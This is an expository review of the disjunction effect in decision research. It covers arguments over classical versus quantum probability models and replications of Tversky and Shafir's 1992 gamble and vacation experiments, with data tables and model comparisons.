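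In their reply to commentators, Pothos and Busemeyer concede that classical probability may still apply even where choices seem to break the law of total probability. They maintain that classical explanations would need parameters added after the fact, and that the explanatory value of these parameters is unclear. Since 2024, critics have disputed the averaging assumption itself. Nasu and Maruyama (2026), in *Modeling the Disjunction Effect within Classical Probability*, prove that a classical model can match any three rates strictly between 0 and 100 per cent. Fitting the three rates is therefore not enough to favour either kind of model.

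## The view that classical probability can account for it

The case against Bayesian models depends on the averaging assumption, under which people who do not know a result must accept a gamble at a rate between the rates of people who know each possible result. Gelastopoulos and Le Mens argue, in a July 2024 preprint and a March 2025 working paper, that neither probability theory nor expected-utility theory supports this assumption. A group can show a disjunction effect even if every member chooses consistently and nobody makes a mistake. Other researchers have kept classical probability but changed the account of how people decide when they lack information. Their models also produce the effect, although some give up expected utility to do so.

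### Hearing a result and conditioning on it

In the expression P(G | W), W is the event that the first gamble was a win, not the event that the participant heard about the win. Conditioning on W only selects the cases where the first gamble was won, but telling participants they won can change what they do.

Suppose that 360 of 1,000 people accept the second gamble without knowing how their coin landed. About 500 of the 1,000 have won, but because nobody knows their own result, it cannot influence them, and winners and losers accept at the same rate of 36 per cent. The law of total probability holds, since half of 36 plus half of 36 is 36. If another 1,000 people do hear the result, and 69 per cent of the winners and 59 per cent of the losers accept, then 64 per cent accept overall, and the law holds again.

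Gelastopoulos and Le Mens write the two situations as two probability distributions, P_u where the result is unrevealed and P_r where it is revealed:

P_u(G) = P(W) × P_u(G | W) + P(L) × P_u(G | L)

P_r(G) = P(W) × P_r(G | W) + P(L) × P_r(G | L)

The supposed violation comes from an equation that takes its left side from one distribution and its right side from the other:

P_u(G) = P(W) × P_r(G | W) + P(L) × P_r(G | L)

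This mixed equation is the averaging assumption in symbols. It fails in the 1992 data, where the left side is 36 per cent and the right side is 64. It would be true if hearing the result did not change the overall acceptance rate, but no axiom of probability guarantees that. The 1992 rates therefore refute only the mixed equation, although *Modeling Human Decision-making* (2018), an overview of the quantum models developed by a research group in Brussels, makes the usual claim that the experiment violates the law of total probability.

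Gelastopoulos and Le Mens do not apply their argument to experiments in which participants guess the unknown outcome before they choose, without being told what it is. A difference in choices between people who guess and people who don't needs a separate explanation.

### A consistent group with a disjunction effect

The mixed equation might still be a reasonable expectation if every group of consistent people satisfied it. Gelastopoulos and Le Mens show that this is not so with a population of two types:

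| | After a win | After a loss | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the people | Accept | Refuse | Refuse |
| The other half | Refuse | Accept | Refuse |
| Acceptance rate | 50% | 50% | 0% |

The unknown rate is as far below the informed rates as it can be, yet nobody violates the sure-thing principle, because everyone chooses differently after a win than after a loss. Lambdin and Burdsal had already pointed out in 2007 that the group pattern does not imply that individuals violate the principle.

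Gelastopoulos and Le Mens state that expected-utility theory allows these preferences, and utilities that produce them are easy to find. In the two examples here, all amounts are measured from before the first gamble. One person values every dollar equally, except that ending $200 down would mean missing the rent, which is as bad as losing $500. Another wants a concert ticket that costs $200 and is worth $300 to them, and has no use for money beyond the ticket price.

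| | Advantage of accepting after a win | After a loss | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person worried about rent | 250 − 200 = +50 | −200 − (−100) = −100 | −25 |
| Person who wants the ticket | 200 − 300 = −100 | −50 − (−100) = +50 | −25 |

Each figure in the last column is the average of the two before it, as the proof of the sure-thing principle requires. Both people therefore refuse when they don't know the result. They hold classical beliefs, condition on what they hear and maximise expected utility without error, so a model of a population of such people is Bayesian and produces the disjunction effect. The proofs in the previous section don't rule out this model, because one depends on the averaging assumption and the other assumes that everyone has the same tastes.

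### The disjunction law

The group pattern alone does not show that any individual violates the sure-thing principle, so Gelastopoulos and Le Mens ask whether any other pattern in the three rates would. If 90 per cent of people would accept after a win and 80 per cent after a loss, at most 10 + 20 = 30 per cent would refuse in at least one case, so at least 70 per cent would accept in both. Under the sure-thing principle, all of these people must also accept when they don't know the result. If fewer than 70 per cent accept without knowing the result, some people must therefore be violating the principle.

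The same reasoning about refusals gives an upper limit. Together, the two limits form what Gelastopoulos and Le Mens call the disjunction law:

win rate + loss rate − 1 ≤ unknown rate ≤ win rate + loss rate

For the separate groups in the 1992 study, the lower limit is 0.69 + 0.57 − 1 = 0.26. The rate when the outcome was unknown was 0.38, so those data do not show that anyone violated the principle. For the vacation problem, the lower limit on buying is 0.54 + 0.57 − 1 = 0.11, and the proportion of students with a pending result who bought the package was 0.32.

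The gamble data could come from people who follow the sure-thing principle. Suppose that, out of 100 people, 26 would accept after either result, 43 only after a win and 31 only after a loss. The acceptance rates would then be 69 per cent after a win and 57 per cent after a loss. When the result is unknown, the principle requires only the first 26 to accept. If 12 of the other 74 also accept, the rate is 38 per cent. Gelastopoulos and Le Mens prove that such a population always exists when the rates satisfy the disjunction law. An experiment that gives each participant only one condition therefore cannot test the principle more strictly than by checking that law.

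In the example, the averaging assumption requires half of the 74 to accept without knowing the result, which would make the unknown rate 26 + 37 = 63 per cent, the average of the two informed rates. Expected-utility theory doesn't require these people to split evenly, since each of them weighs the possible gain in one case against the possible loss in the other. But it doesn't explain why they would split as unevenly as 62 refusals to 12 acceptances either. To explain that, one would have to suppose that most people who would play after only one result, like the person worried about rent, care more about avoiding the gamble in the bad case than about taking it in the good one.

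For this reason, Gelastopoulos and Le Mens seem to go too far when they call the group pattern irrelevant to decision theory. Decision theory still needs to explain why people become less willing to gamble when they lack information, even though the pattern is not evidence of inconsistency.

The disjunction law rules out little when the informed rates are near one half. If both are 50 per cent, it allows any unknown rate. It is most useful when nearly everyone makes the same choice in both informed conditions. In the prisoner's dilemma, where the informed defection rates were 97 and 84 per cent, the law requires an unknown rate of at least 81 per cent, but the observed rate was 63 per cent.

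Group rates can also hide violations. In another example from Gelastopoulos and Le Mens, half the people accept after a win and after a loss but refuse when they do not know the outcome, and the other half do the opposite. All three acceptance rates are 50 per cent, although everyone violates the sure-thing principle. The example refutes some researchers' claim that the principle follows from the law of total probability, since the law holds in both the revealed and the unrevealed condition.

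### Errors and the individual answers of 1992

Gelastopoulos and Le Mens do not dispute the evidence from individual answers, and they count the same 30 violations among the 98 students. Consistent people who never made errors would produce no violations, so the question for a Bayesian model of the gamble is whether consistent people who sometimes make errors could produce 30.

The most common set of answers, which 26 students gave, was to accept after a win and after a loss but refuse when the result was unknown. Suppose everyone has consistent preferences but gives the wrong answer to any question with probability e. Someone who wants to accept every time will show this pattern if only the answer in the unknown condition is wrong, which has probability (1 − e) × (1 − e) × e. Someone who wants to accept only after a win is equally likely to show it, by giving the wrong answer only after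 a loss, and so is someone who wants to accept only after a loss, by giving the wrong answer only after a win. Anyone else who obeys the sure-thing principle would have to make at least two errors.

So whatever the mix of people, the expected share with this pattern is at most e(1 − e)². This bound is largest when e is one third, where it equals 4/27, or 14.8 per cent, which is 14 or 15 of 98 students. Even if people got a third of their answers wrong and the true share were that high, 26 or more students would show the pattern in only about two in a thousand experiments.

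People may make more errors when a decision is close, and a mixture of people with different error rates could produce a figure nearer to 26. The calculation therefore rules out only the simplest account, in which consistent Bayesians make errors at a constant rate. Still, the two-type population and others like it explain the 1992 group rates much better than they explain the individual students' choices.

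### People who expect neither result

Nasu and Maruyama accept the argument about revealed results but think that it leaves the main question open. If W means that the coin actually came up a win, the law for uninformed people reduces to the statement that 36 is the average of 36 and 36, which is true whatever the data and is uninformative about how people decide. Researchers who use the formula as a model of thinking take W to mean that the participant expects a win.

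Under that reading, putting the informed rates into the formula means assuming that every uninformed participant is already certain of one result or the other and acts like someone who has been told that result. Nasu and Maruyama call this the "certainty-only" premise. It is the same idea as Busemeyer and colleagues' two-state model.

They replace it with a model in which expectations come in degrees. They apply it to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. A player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. In Shafir and Tversky's experiment, players defected 97 per cent of the time when they knew that the other player had defected, 84 per cent when they knew that the other had cooperated, and 63 per cent when they did not know.

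Each player in the model has a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly they expect the other to defect. Suppose that 10 per cent of players are sure that the other will cooperate and behave like those who know it, and that another 10 per cent are sure that the other will defect and behave accordingly. The remaining 80 per cent are somewhere in between and defect at an unknown rate q. The law of total probability then requires

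0.63 = 0.1 × 0.84 + 0.1 × 0.97 + 0.8 × q

which gives q = 0.56. The law now has three terms, and the data are consistent with it. If each of the two certain groups makes up a share t of the players, a and b are the informed rates and u is the unknown rate, then in general

q = (u − t(a + b)) / (1 − 2t)

Nasu and Maruyama prove that if t is small enough, q always lies between 0 and 1, so their model can match any three rates strictly between 0 and 100 per cent, including any that a quantum model generates. In their view, the real difference between the two approaches is where they locate uncertainty. In the classical model, each person has a definite degree of expectation, which varies from person to person, while in the quantum model the uncertainty is within one person's state of mind, as a superposition.

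This flexibility is also the model's main weakness, because a model that can fit any three rates does not predict any of them. The size of the certain groups is a free choice. With 1 per cent of people in each, the middle group must defect 62 per cent of the time to match the observed rate, and with 18 per cent in each, 48 per cent of the time. The model would also fit invented data in which 5 per cent of people choose an option in both informed conditions and 95 per cent choose it in the unknown one. With 1 per cent in each certain group, the middle group would need to choose it about 97 per cent of the time.

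The model could make predictions if researchers measured what players expect, as Nasu and Maruyama recommend. They could ask players how likely the other is to defect, then check whether those with middling expectations defect much less than those who are nearly certain either way. Measuring expectations would add little in the two-stage gamble, because participants knew that the odds were even. Almost all of them presumably belonged to the middle group, so that group's rate is just the rate observed when the outcome was unknown.

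The model also obeys the law of total probability without requiring people to obey the sure-thing principle. If each rate is read as a share of people, and 97 and 84 per cent would defect in the two informed conditions, at least 81 per cent would defect in both. For only 63 per cent to defect in the unknown condition, at least 18 per cent must violate the principle. Expected utility theory rules this out whatever people's tastes, even if they like cooperating. Nasu and Maruyama's result therefore defends classical probability but not the Bayesian model as a whole, because it doesn't explain why anyone with middling expectations should cooperate.

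### Hidden variables

Another way to enrich a classical model is to add a hidden variable, which the experimenter cannot observe. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables connected by arrows, in which the probabilities of each variable's values depend on the values of the variables that point to it. The hidden variable could be the type of person who is choosing, such as the rent-payer or the ticket-buyer above.

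Wichert and Moreira (2018), in *Are quantum-like Bayesian networks more powerful than classical Bayesian networks?*, examined this idea for the prisoner's dilemma. According to Nasu and Maruyama, Wichert and Moreira found that classical networks with hidden variables can match the observed pattern, but that the hidden structure becomes increasingly complex and no single simple model covers both the informed and the unknown conditions. They took this as a reason to prefer a quantum-like network.

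Adding hidden types to a single distribution does not by itself account for the effect, because the law of total probability holds however many types there are. The network also needs a variable for whether the person has heard the outcome. A hidden type can then determine what someone does with and without that information, and the two-type population is a very small network of this kind. But both of its types obey the sure-thing principle, so a network of such people cannot match the game rates, which break the disjunction law. To match them, the network needs at least some hidden types who violate the principle, and then it only describes the violation.

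### A Markov model that depends on what people know

The Markov model in the previous section failed because it assumed that people move between states at the same speeds in every condition. Xin, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2022) drop this restriction in *A More Realistic Markov Process Model for Explaining the Disjunction Effect*. Their model also has four states, each pairing a belief with an intention. Players are drawn towards states with better payoffs and, because they want to be consistent, towards states where belief and intention match, such as expecting cooperation and intending to cooperate.

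The player's knowledge affects both pulls. A player who knows that the other has defected can change their intention but not their belief, so they compare only the two payoffs still possible. A player who doesn't know what the other did can move among all four states. Xin and colleagues also object that in the earlier models, both Markov and quantum, informed players can come to disbelieve what they have just been told.

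The model also makes the wish for consistency stronger when the player is more uncertain. It measures uncertainty by Shannon entropy, which for equally likely states is the number of yes-or-no questions needed to single one out. An informed player starts with two possible states and needs one question, while an uninformed player starts with four and needs two. At that point the model's formula gives consistency about 85 per cent of the influence for the informed player and 99 per cent for the uninformed one. The payoffs gain influence as players make up their minds, and deliberation ends when the probabilities stop changing.

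Xin and colleagues based their model on the idea that people rely more on intuition when a problem is complicated. They fitted it to several prisoner's dilemma experiments, and in most cases it matched the data better than the quantum model did, even after a penalty for the number of parameters. On two data sets the quantum model failed to reproduce the disjunction pattern at all.

They also tested how flexible the models are by trying every combination of 100 values of each parameter. The quantum model produced four orderings of the three rates. Two of these had never been observed, and they took up a large part of the model's range. Most settings of the Markov model gave one of the two orderings that experiments have found. This is an answer to Pothos and Busemeyer's complaint that classical explanations need parameters added after the fact. The Markov model was designed after the data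 were known, but it can't fit every pattern of results.

Whether the model applies beyond the prisoner's dilemma is less clear. In the game, a pull towards consistency lowers the defection rate towards one half, which is consistent with the observed 63 per cent. For the gamble, the natural equivalent is that people who believe they won want to play and people who believe they lost want to refuse. From an even start, this pull alone would leave half of them playing, and the payoffs would presumably raise that figure. In the 1992 experiment, however, 36 per cent played when the outcome was unknown, which is lower than this account would suggest.

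The players in Xin and colleagues' model follow classical probability, but they also have a wish for consistency, which is not part of expected utility. The model shows that the earlier Markov proof depended on fixed speeds of movement, but not that the players are choosing rationally.

### Expected utility from a single sample

Nobandegani, da Silva Castanheira and colleagues (2019), in *A Resource-Rational Mechanistic Approach to One-shot Non-cooperative Games*, stay closer to the Bayesian tradition. They propose that players want to maximise expected utility but cannot calculate it exactly, so they estimate it by imagining a few possible outcomes. They claim that theirs is the first Bayesian explanation of the prisoner's dilemma result to describe the mental steps involved.

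The model assumes that players draw only one sample, since there is evidence that people often use very few. It also assumes that they think the other player is equally likely to cooperate or defect, and that they value gains and losses along an S-shaped curve like that of prospect theory, with a gain of x worth x^0.85. In the model, large differences in utility are also more likely to come to mind than small ones, because this gives the most accurate estimate from a limited number of samples.

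In one of Shafir and Tversky's games, mutual cooperation paid 75 points and mutual defection 30, while a player who defected against a cooperator got 85 and left the other with 25. The model treats cooperating and defecting as two separate gambles. A single sample is therefore one imagined payoff from each, which gives four possible comparisons. The last column follows from the model's formula:

| Imagined payoff from cooperating | Imagined payoff from defecting | Better choice | Chance of this comparison |
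|---|---|---|---|
| 75 (other cooperates) | 85 (other cooperates) | Defect | 8% |
| 75 (other cooperates) | 30 (other defects) | Cooperate | 37% |
| 25 (other defects) | 85 (other cooperates) | Defect | 49% |
| 25 (other defects) | 30 (other defects) | Defect | 5% |

The player cooperates 37 per cent of the time, exactly the rate in the experiment. A player who knows the other's move can only compare payoffs of 75 and 85, or 25 and 30, and so defects every time. In the experiment, informed players cooperated 16 per cent of the time when the other had cooperated and 3 per cent when the other had defected.

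Players cooperate only when they compare 75 with 30, imagining that the other player cooperates in one case and defects in the other. But the other's move does not depend on the player's choice. A player who imagined the same move for both options would always defect. On this account, the pattern arises because people fail to hold the other's move fixed while comparing their options, which is close to Tversky and Shafir's idea that people do not follow each branch to its end. Nobandegani and colleagues consider this a sensible use of limited mental effort.

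When players draw more samples, the mistake averages out and cooperation falls. The paper connects this with a study in which people who scored higher on an intelligence test defected more often, and with evidence that people who deliberate longer also defect more often.

This model is Bayesian in a broad sense, since its players hold classical beliefs and choose by expected utility with random error. The proof about noisy choosers does not apply to it because its errors differ between conditions. A player who does not know the other's move has more to imagine and so makes more mistakes. Nobandegani and colleagues still describe the result as a violation of the law of total probability, although their explanation is classical and only the averaging assumption fails.

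The gamble is again harder to explain. With the same utilities and one sample, the formula gives acceptance rates of 64 per cent after a win, 64 per cent after a loss and 59 per cent when the result is unknown, which is a very small disjunction effect. Extra error, like guessing, pulls the rate towards one half, so it cannot explain a rate of 36 per cent.

### The quantum side on classical models

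Some researchers who work on quantum models have reached a similar conclusion about classical probability. *Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories* (Tull and Ozawa, 2026) describes each decision as a process that takes in a state of mind and returns an answer and a new state of mind. In what it calls a Bayesian model, answering leaves the state unchanged. It shows that such models cannot produce order effects, or cases where asking one question changes the overall answers to the next.

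They use "Bayesian" more narrowly than "classical". They prove that if answering a question can change a person's state of mind, a classical Markov model can reproduce practically any set of answers to questions asked in sequence, provided only that later questions do not affect earlier answers. In the proof, the state records every question and answer so far, and the model draws the next answer with the frequency observed after that history. For the poll about Clinton and Gore, three states are enough: not yet asked, has just said yes, and has just said no.

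Like Nasu and Maruyama's result, this theorem shows that the data are compatible with classical probability, but the model it constructs does little more than reproduce them. Tull and Ozawa observe that most comparisons in the literature are between simple quantum models and Bayesian ones, both of which have fewer parameters than a general classical model. Having fewer parameters is still an argument for the quantum models, though a limited one. Quantum models of this simple kind cannot produce order effects in people who also repeat their earlier answer when asked the same question again.

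The theorem covers sequences of questions. Participants in the gamble were told a result rather than asked about it, so the theorem bears on the disjunction effect only by analogy. To rule out classical models, Tull and Ozawa propose looking at pairs of decisions that a person makes in parallel. If each answer depends only on its own part of a shared state of mind, classical probability limits how strongly the two answers can be correlated. These limits are called Bell inequalities. Answers that violated them would rule out every classical model of this form, however many hidden variables it had. The two-stage gamble cannot provide such a test because it asks for only one decision at a time.

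## Repeating the gamble and vacation experiments

Classical and quantum modellers have argued mainly over three acceptance rates from the 1992 gamble experiment: 69 per cent after a win, 59 per cent after a loss and 36 per cent when students did not know the result. Researchers have replicated the vacation result, but in the gamble they have usually found a much smaller effect, no effect or a reverse effect.

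### Lower stakes and real money

Kuhberger, Komunska and Perner (2001), in *The Disjunction Effect*, ran the gamble four times with students in Salzburg. The first experiment used the original stakes, converted into Austrian schillings, and the other three used stakes a tenth as large. In the third, the same 35 people answered all three questions in random order, and in the fourth, students played for real money. None of the four produced a statistically significant disjunction effect. *Quantum Phase Stability in Human Cognition* lists the acceptance rates:

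| Salzburg experiment | After a win | After a loss | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original stakes, separate groups | 60% | 47% | 47% |
| Low stakes, separate groups | 83% | 70% | 62% |
| Low stakes, same people | 80% | 37% | 43% |
| Low stakes, real money | 68% | 32% | 38% |

In the real-money experiment, students risked their own money and learned only at the end that the researchers would cancel their debts. The disjunction effect appeared with neither real nor imaginary money, but the acceptance rates differed. After losing real money, 32 per cent played on, compared with 70 per cent of the separate group that had lost the same imaginary sum. Broekaert and colleagues write that students behaved no differently with real money than with imaginary, which is true of the disjunction effect but not of the acceptance rates.

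This limits what the third and fourth experiments can show. Tversky and Shafir's explanation applies to people who would play after either result but for different reasons. In these two experiments most students refused after a loss, so the explanation applies to few of them. The first two experiments are better tests. In the first, students played at the same rate when the result was unknown as they did after a loss. In the second, the rate was 8 points lower when the result was unknown, which is the predicted direction but well short of the 19- and 23-point gaps in 1992.

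### Which participants test the principle

Lambdin and Burdsal (2007), in *The disjunction effect reexamined*, objected that researchers testing the sure-thing principle were inferring individual choices from group rates, an error their subtitle calls the "fallacy of unspecified percentage comparisons". They argued that only a within-subjects design can test the principle, and that the relevant participants are those who accept in both informed conditions. Researchers have since used the disjunction law to show that separate groups can sometimes reveal a violation.

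Only the third Salzburg experiment counts by Lambdin and Burdsal's standard. Broekaert and colleagues report that Lambdin and Burdsal thought its results might be significant after all when analysed this way. Of the 35 participants, 13 accepted the gamble in both informed conditions, and 3 of those 13 refused it when they did not know the result. In 1992, 26 of 40 such participants had refused.

Lambdin and Burdsal also ran their own experiments at Wichita State University in Kansas. In the coin experiment, 55 people answered all three questions in random order. Their acceptance rates were 64 per cent after a win, 47 per cent after a loss and 38 per cent when the result was unknown. Of the 21 who accepted both after a win and after a loss, 9 refused when the result was unknown.

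The group rates show a weak disjunction effect. The acceptance rate was 9 points, or five people, lower when the result was unknown than after a loss. Twelve people accepted after a loss but refused without knowing the result, while seven did the opposite. If people were equally likely to switch in either direction, a split at least this uneven would occur more than a third of the time.

Two further experiments used weighted dice, with different odds and payoffs. In one, the unknown rate was 24 per cent, below the informed rates of 53 and 38 per cent. In the other, it was 60 per cent, between informed rates of 73 and 49 per cent. Overall, the unknown rate was below both informed rates in three of the seven experiments in Salzburg and Wichita. None reproduced the 1992 pattern, in which most people accepted after a win, most accepted after a loss and most refused when they did not know the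 outcome.

Some later papers describe these results as confirming the original. Moreira and Wichert (2014), in *Interference Effects in Quantum Belief Networks*, give one set of rates for each paper: 72, 47 and 48 per cent for Salzburg, and 63, 45 and 41 per cent for Wichita. These figures are close to the averages over each paper's experiments. Moreira and Wichert call the results similar to those of 1992 and average all three papers, which gives 68, 50 and 42 per cent. The 8-point gap between the averages after a loss and in the unknown condition comes almost entirely from the 1992 data. Without those data, the two averages are 46 and 44.5 per cent.

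### Students in Bengaluru and St Petersburg

Most of the early participants were American or Austrian, and attitudes to gambling may differ between cultures. Mukhopadhyay, Nagaraj and Roy (2017), in *New Empirical Evidence on Disjunction Effect and Cultural Dependence*, therefore tried the gamble with 101 engineering students in Bengaluru, India. Each student guessed how a real coin would land, winning 100 rupees if right and losing 50 if wrong. The second gamble had double the stakes, whereas in 1992 the two gambles were identical.

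Of the 34 students who learned that they had won, 76 per cent wanted to play again, as did 58 per cent of the 36 who learned that they had lost and 55 per cent of the 31 who did not learn the result. One more acceptance in the last group would have made its rate almost equal to that of the students who had lost.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues nevertheless concluded that there was a disjunction effect among women. Of the 17 women who learned that they had lost, 9 played again, compared with 7 of the 17 who did not know the result, a difference of two students. Among men, the rate for those who did not know the result was between the rates for those who knew they had won and those who knew they had lost. The conclusion also rests on an unsuitable test. The researchers should have compared the rates with each other, but they checked whether each was significantly above 50 per cent, and counted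 it as a sign of the effect when the informed students' rate was and the uninformed students' rate was not. A small group needs a higher rate to reach significance than a large one, and there were 70 informed students and only 31 uninformed ones.

*Quantum Phase Stability in Human Cognition* reports a repeat of the gamble with 85 students at a technical school in St Petersburg, using imaginary money. Each student answered seven questions in random order, each about one of the three versions of the gamble, and was told to choose the first answer that came to mind. Far fewer of these students wanted to gamble: 30 per cent after a win, 24 per cent after a loss and 17 per cent without knowing the result.

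In this experiment, the St Petersburg team aimed to predict the unknown rate in advance. They calculated the angle in the quantum model of the gamble for six earlier experiments, found an average of 107 degrees, and assumed that it would be the same for their students. With informed rates of 30 and 24 per cent, this angle gives an unknown rate of 19 per cent, close to the 17 per cent they observed. The averaging assumption gives 27 per cent if a win and a loss are equally likely.

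A simpler rule makes the same prediction. In the same six experiments, the unknown rate averaged 71 per cent of the midpoint between the informed rates, and 71 per cent of 27 is also 19. The successful prediction is therefore some evidence that uncertainty reduces gambling by a fairly constant proportion, but it does not favour quantum probability over any other account of the reduction. The choice of experiments also matters, because the team left out four whose set-up differed from the rest, and in three of those the unknown rate was not below both informed rates.

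### A larger repetition of both problems

In *Revisiting Tversky and Shafir's (1992) Disjunction Effect*, Ziano, Kong and colleagues (2021) repeated both the gamble and the vacation problem with 890 people recruited online. They randomly assigned participants to see either one version of each problem, as in the original separate groups, or every version.

They used Cramér's V to measure how much the answers differed between conditions. It ranges from 0 to 1, and is 0 when people answer in the same proportions in every condition. For the original gamble, with acceptance rates of 69, 57 and 38 per cent in the separate groups, it is 0.26.

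| Problem | Cramér's V in 1992 | Cramér's V in the repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Vacation | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Gamble | 0.26 | 0.11 |

The vacation result was at least as strong as before. The 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, was 0.24 to 0.37 in the repetition and 0.14 to 0.32 in the original. For the gamble, the new value of 0.11 was below the original interval of 0.14 to 0.39.

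A low unknown rate and a difference between winners and losers can both raise Cramér's V, but its value still puts an upper limit on the disjunction effect. With three groups of equal size, a value of 0.11 means that the unknown rate was at most about 12 points below the average of the informed rates, compared with 25 points below in 1992.

The results were very similar for participants who saw every version. In the vacation problem, this fits poorly with Tversky and Shafir's view that people stop violating the sure-thing principle once they see what they would do after each result. Participants who had considered both a pass and a fail still tended to pay for the chance to wait. Seeing the other versions would not be expected to change their minds if they wait because they are unsure of their preferences, or because $5 is a small price for more time.

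No later replication of the gamble has gained much notice. The replication atlas of FORRT, an organisation that promotes reproducible research, lists only the replication by Ziano and colleagues under *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty*, and classes its outcome as mixed. Gelastopoulos and Le Mens list no more recent experiment on the two-stage gamble. Much of the modelling work since 2021 has used data from the prisoner's dilemma instead.

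### Changing the stakes and the order of the questions

Broekaert and colleagues ran the largest study of the gamble. They recruited Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for short paid tasks, and paid them 90 cents each. The gambles were imaginary, and the stakes ranged from winning $50 or losing $25 to winning $400 or losing $200.

In a preliminary experiment, 94 people answered all three versions at every level of stakes, in random order. There was no disjunction effect at any level. A second group answered only the informed versions, and a third answered only the unknown version. At the lowest stakes, 68 per cent accepted after a win, 71 per cent after a loss and 87 per cent without knowing the result. This reverse effect was no longer statistically significant after correction for testing five levels of stakes.

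The main experiment tested whether the order of the questions mattered. One group answered a block of informed gambles and then a block of unknown ones, and the other group answered the blocks in the opposite order. Each block also included single gambles with no earlier result, which measured how willing a person was to gamble in general. Each participant answered 25 gambles, and the median time was about nine minutes.

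Two further questions checked whether people were paying attention. They looked like ordinary gambles, but each contained a sentence telling the participant which answer to give. Of the 1,119 people with complete records, 822 passed both checks. Broekaert and colleagues excluded the other 297, who gambled about as often whatever the stakes, which suggests they were not reading the questions closely.

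At the original stakes of $200 and $100, the acceptance rates were:

| Order of the blocks | After a win | After a loss | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed gambles first (407 people) | 60% | 73% | 67% |
| Unknown gambles first (415 people) | 58% | 65% | 70% |

People who saw the informed gambles first showed no disjunction effect, because their acceptance rate for the unknown gambles was between their rates for the two kinds of informed gambles. Those who saw the unknown gambles first showed a reverse effect at every level of stakes. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if there were really none, was about 6 in a million.

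Broekaert and colleagues then divided participants by their answers to the ten single gambles. The 393 who accepted all ten formed the less risk-averse group, and the other 429 formed the more risk-averse group. The less risk-averse participants played much more often after a loss than after a win, but showed no significant disjunction effect or reverse effect in either order.

Among the more risk-averse participants, the order of the blocks changed the direction of the effect. The 222 who saw the unknown gambles first showed a clear reverse effect, with a p-value of 0.0002 against the rate after a win and a smaller p-value against the rate after a loss. The 207 who saw the informed gambles first showed a small disjunction effect, with a p-value of 0.045. Many people gambled equally often in the two conditions being compared, and the standard test discards such ties. When Broekaert and colleagues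 corrected for the ties, the p-value rose to 0.062, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

The evidence for this disjunction effect is weaker than either figure suggests. Both come from a one-sided test for a lower rate in the unknown condition, and a two-sided test would roughly double them. The effect also appeared only after the researchers divided the sample, at a cut-off they chose because so many people had accepted all ten single gambles. The evidence for the reverse effect is much stronger, since it appeared in the undivided sample and at all five stake levels.

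Broekaert and colleagues speculate that risk-averse people who have just imagined several losses carry those losses over into the unknown gambles and become more cautious. This could explain the difference between their two orders, but not the original result. In the 1992 experiment with separate groups, only 38 per cent of students in the unknown condition accepted, although they had not answered the win or lose version. Tversky and Shafir also found a reverse effect when the unknown version came directly after the informed ones on the same page, the opposite of what the carry-over explanation implies.

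Other differences may matter as much as the order. The 1992 students saw each version once, among other problems, with days between versions. The online participants saw a new gamble about every 20 seconds, and some adopted one policy for all of them. One person who always accepted wrote that "it was always monetarily wise to flip the coin again". Another, who always refused, thought gambling foolish. The result of an imaginary first toss makes no difference to people who decide this way. At the original stakes, 37 per cent of those who saw the informed gambles first accepted in all three conditions, compared with 14 per cent in 1992.

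### Three models of the same answers

Broekaert and colleagues used these data to compare a logistic model, a Markov model and a quantum model. All three assume that the appeal of the second gamble depends on the stakes, X, through a straight line with its own intercept and slope for a win and for a loss. The logistic model turns this appeal, U, into a probability of accepting with the logistic function described earlier, and an extra parameter sets how strongly people respond to it. When the result is unknown, the model uses a weighted average:

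U(unknown) = w × U(win) + (1 − w) × U(loss)

The Markov and quantum models are versions of the four-state models described earlier. To account for the order of the blocks, all three models also let other gambles influence the current one. A person who has just read that they won may still be thinking partly of a loss from a few questions earlier, and impressions from the first block carry over into the second.

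Each model has nine adjustable parameters to fit 30 acceptance rates, one for each combination of stakes, condition and order. Broekaert and colleagues fitted the models separately to the more and less risk-averse groups. They measured the misfit by a statistic called G. If o is an observed rate, e the rate that the model gives and N the number of people, then

G = 2N × sum of [o × ln(o/e) + (1 − o) × ln((1 − o)/(1 − e))]

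with the sum taken separately for each order and the two results added together. G is 0 for a perfect fit. Because the models have equal numbers of parameters, a penalty for complexity would not change their ranking.

| Model | Less risk-averse | More risk-averse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 62.15 | 61.00 | 123.15 |
| Markov | 70.96 | 52.77 | 123.73 |
| Quantum | 18.96 | 23.23 | 42.19 |

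The quantum model fits much better, and its scores are also good in absolute terms. With 30 rates and nine parameters, a correct model should score about 21 in each group. This figure is only a rough guide because it assumes the 30 rates are independent, but each person contributed to 15 of them.

Broekaert and colleagues attribute the poor fit of the other two models to the limits that classical logic places on probabilities. But both models also assume a form of averaging. The logistic model averages the appeal of the gamble after a win and after a loss. The Markov model starts people who don't know the result in a mixture of the win and loss states, then applies the same deliberation process to everyone. So neither model can predict an unknown rate outside the two informed rates for participants who saw the blocks in the same order. Broekaert and colleagues concede that a Markov model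 might do this if it allowed for noise between a person's state and their decision. They did not test a classical model without the averaging assumption, such as one with several types of people or one in which deliberation depends on what a person knows.

The scores also suggest that the disjunction and reverse effects are not the main source of the quantum model's advantage. It beat the next-best model by 43 points among the less risk-averse participants, who showed no significant effect of either kind, but by only 30 points among the more risk-averse, who showed a clear reverse effect. The quantum model must therefore also describe something else better, perhaps how gambling depends on the stakes and the first result.

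The quantum model, like the classical models, had to change to fit new data. Earlier quantum models of the gamble did not cover order effects, so Broekaert and colleagues added parameters for the influence of neighbouring questions. One of these sets the angle between the thought of a win and the thought of a loss for people who have already seen the informed gambles. This parameter can produce either a disjunction effect or a reverse effect, so the model did not predict which would appear.

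### What individual answers can prove

In 1992, 26 of the 98 students accepted after both a win and a loss but refused when they did not know the result, which is the number expected if the students' three answers had been unrelated. Broekaert and colleagues list how often each set of answers occurred in the Salzburg and Wichita experiments and in the larger online study, so the same calculation is possible for those.

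| Experiment | Refused only when unknown | Expected if answers were unrelated | Refused only after a loss | Refused only after a win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 1992 (98 people) | 26 | 26 | 11 | 6 |
| Salzburg, third experiment (35) | 3 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Wichita, coin (55) | 9 | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Online, informed first (407) | 33 | 59 | 31 | 79 |
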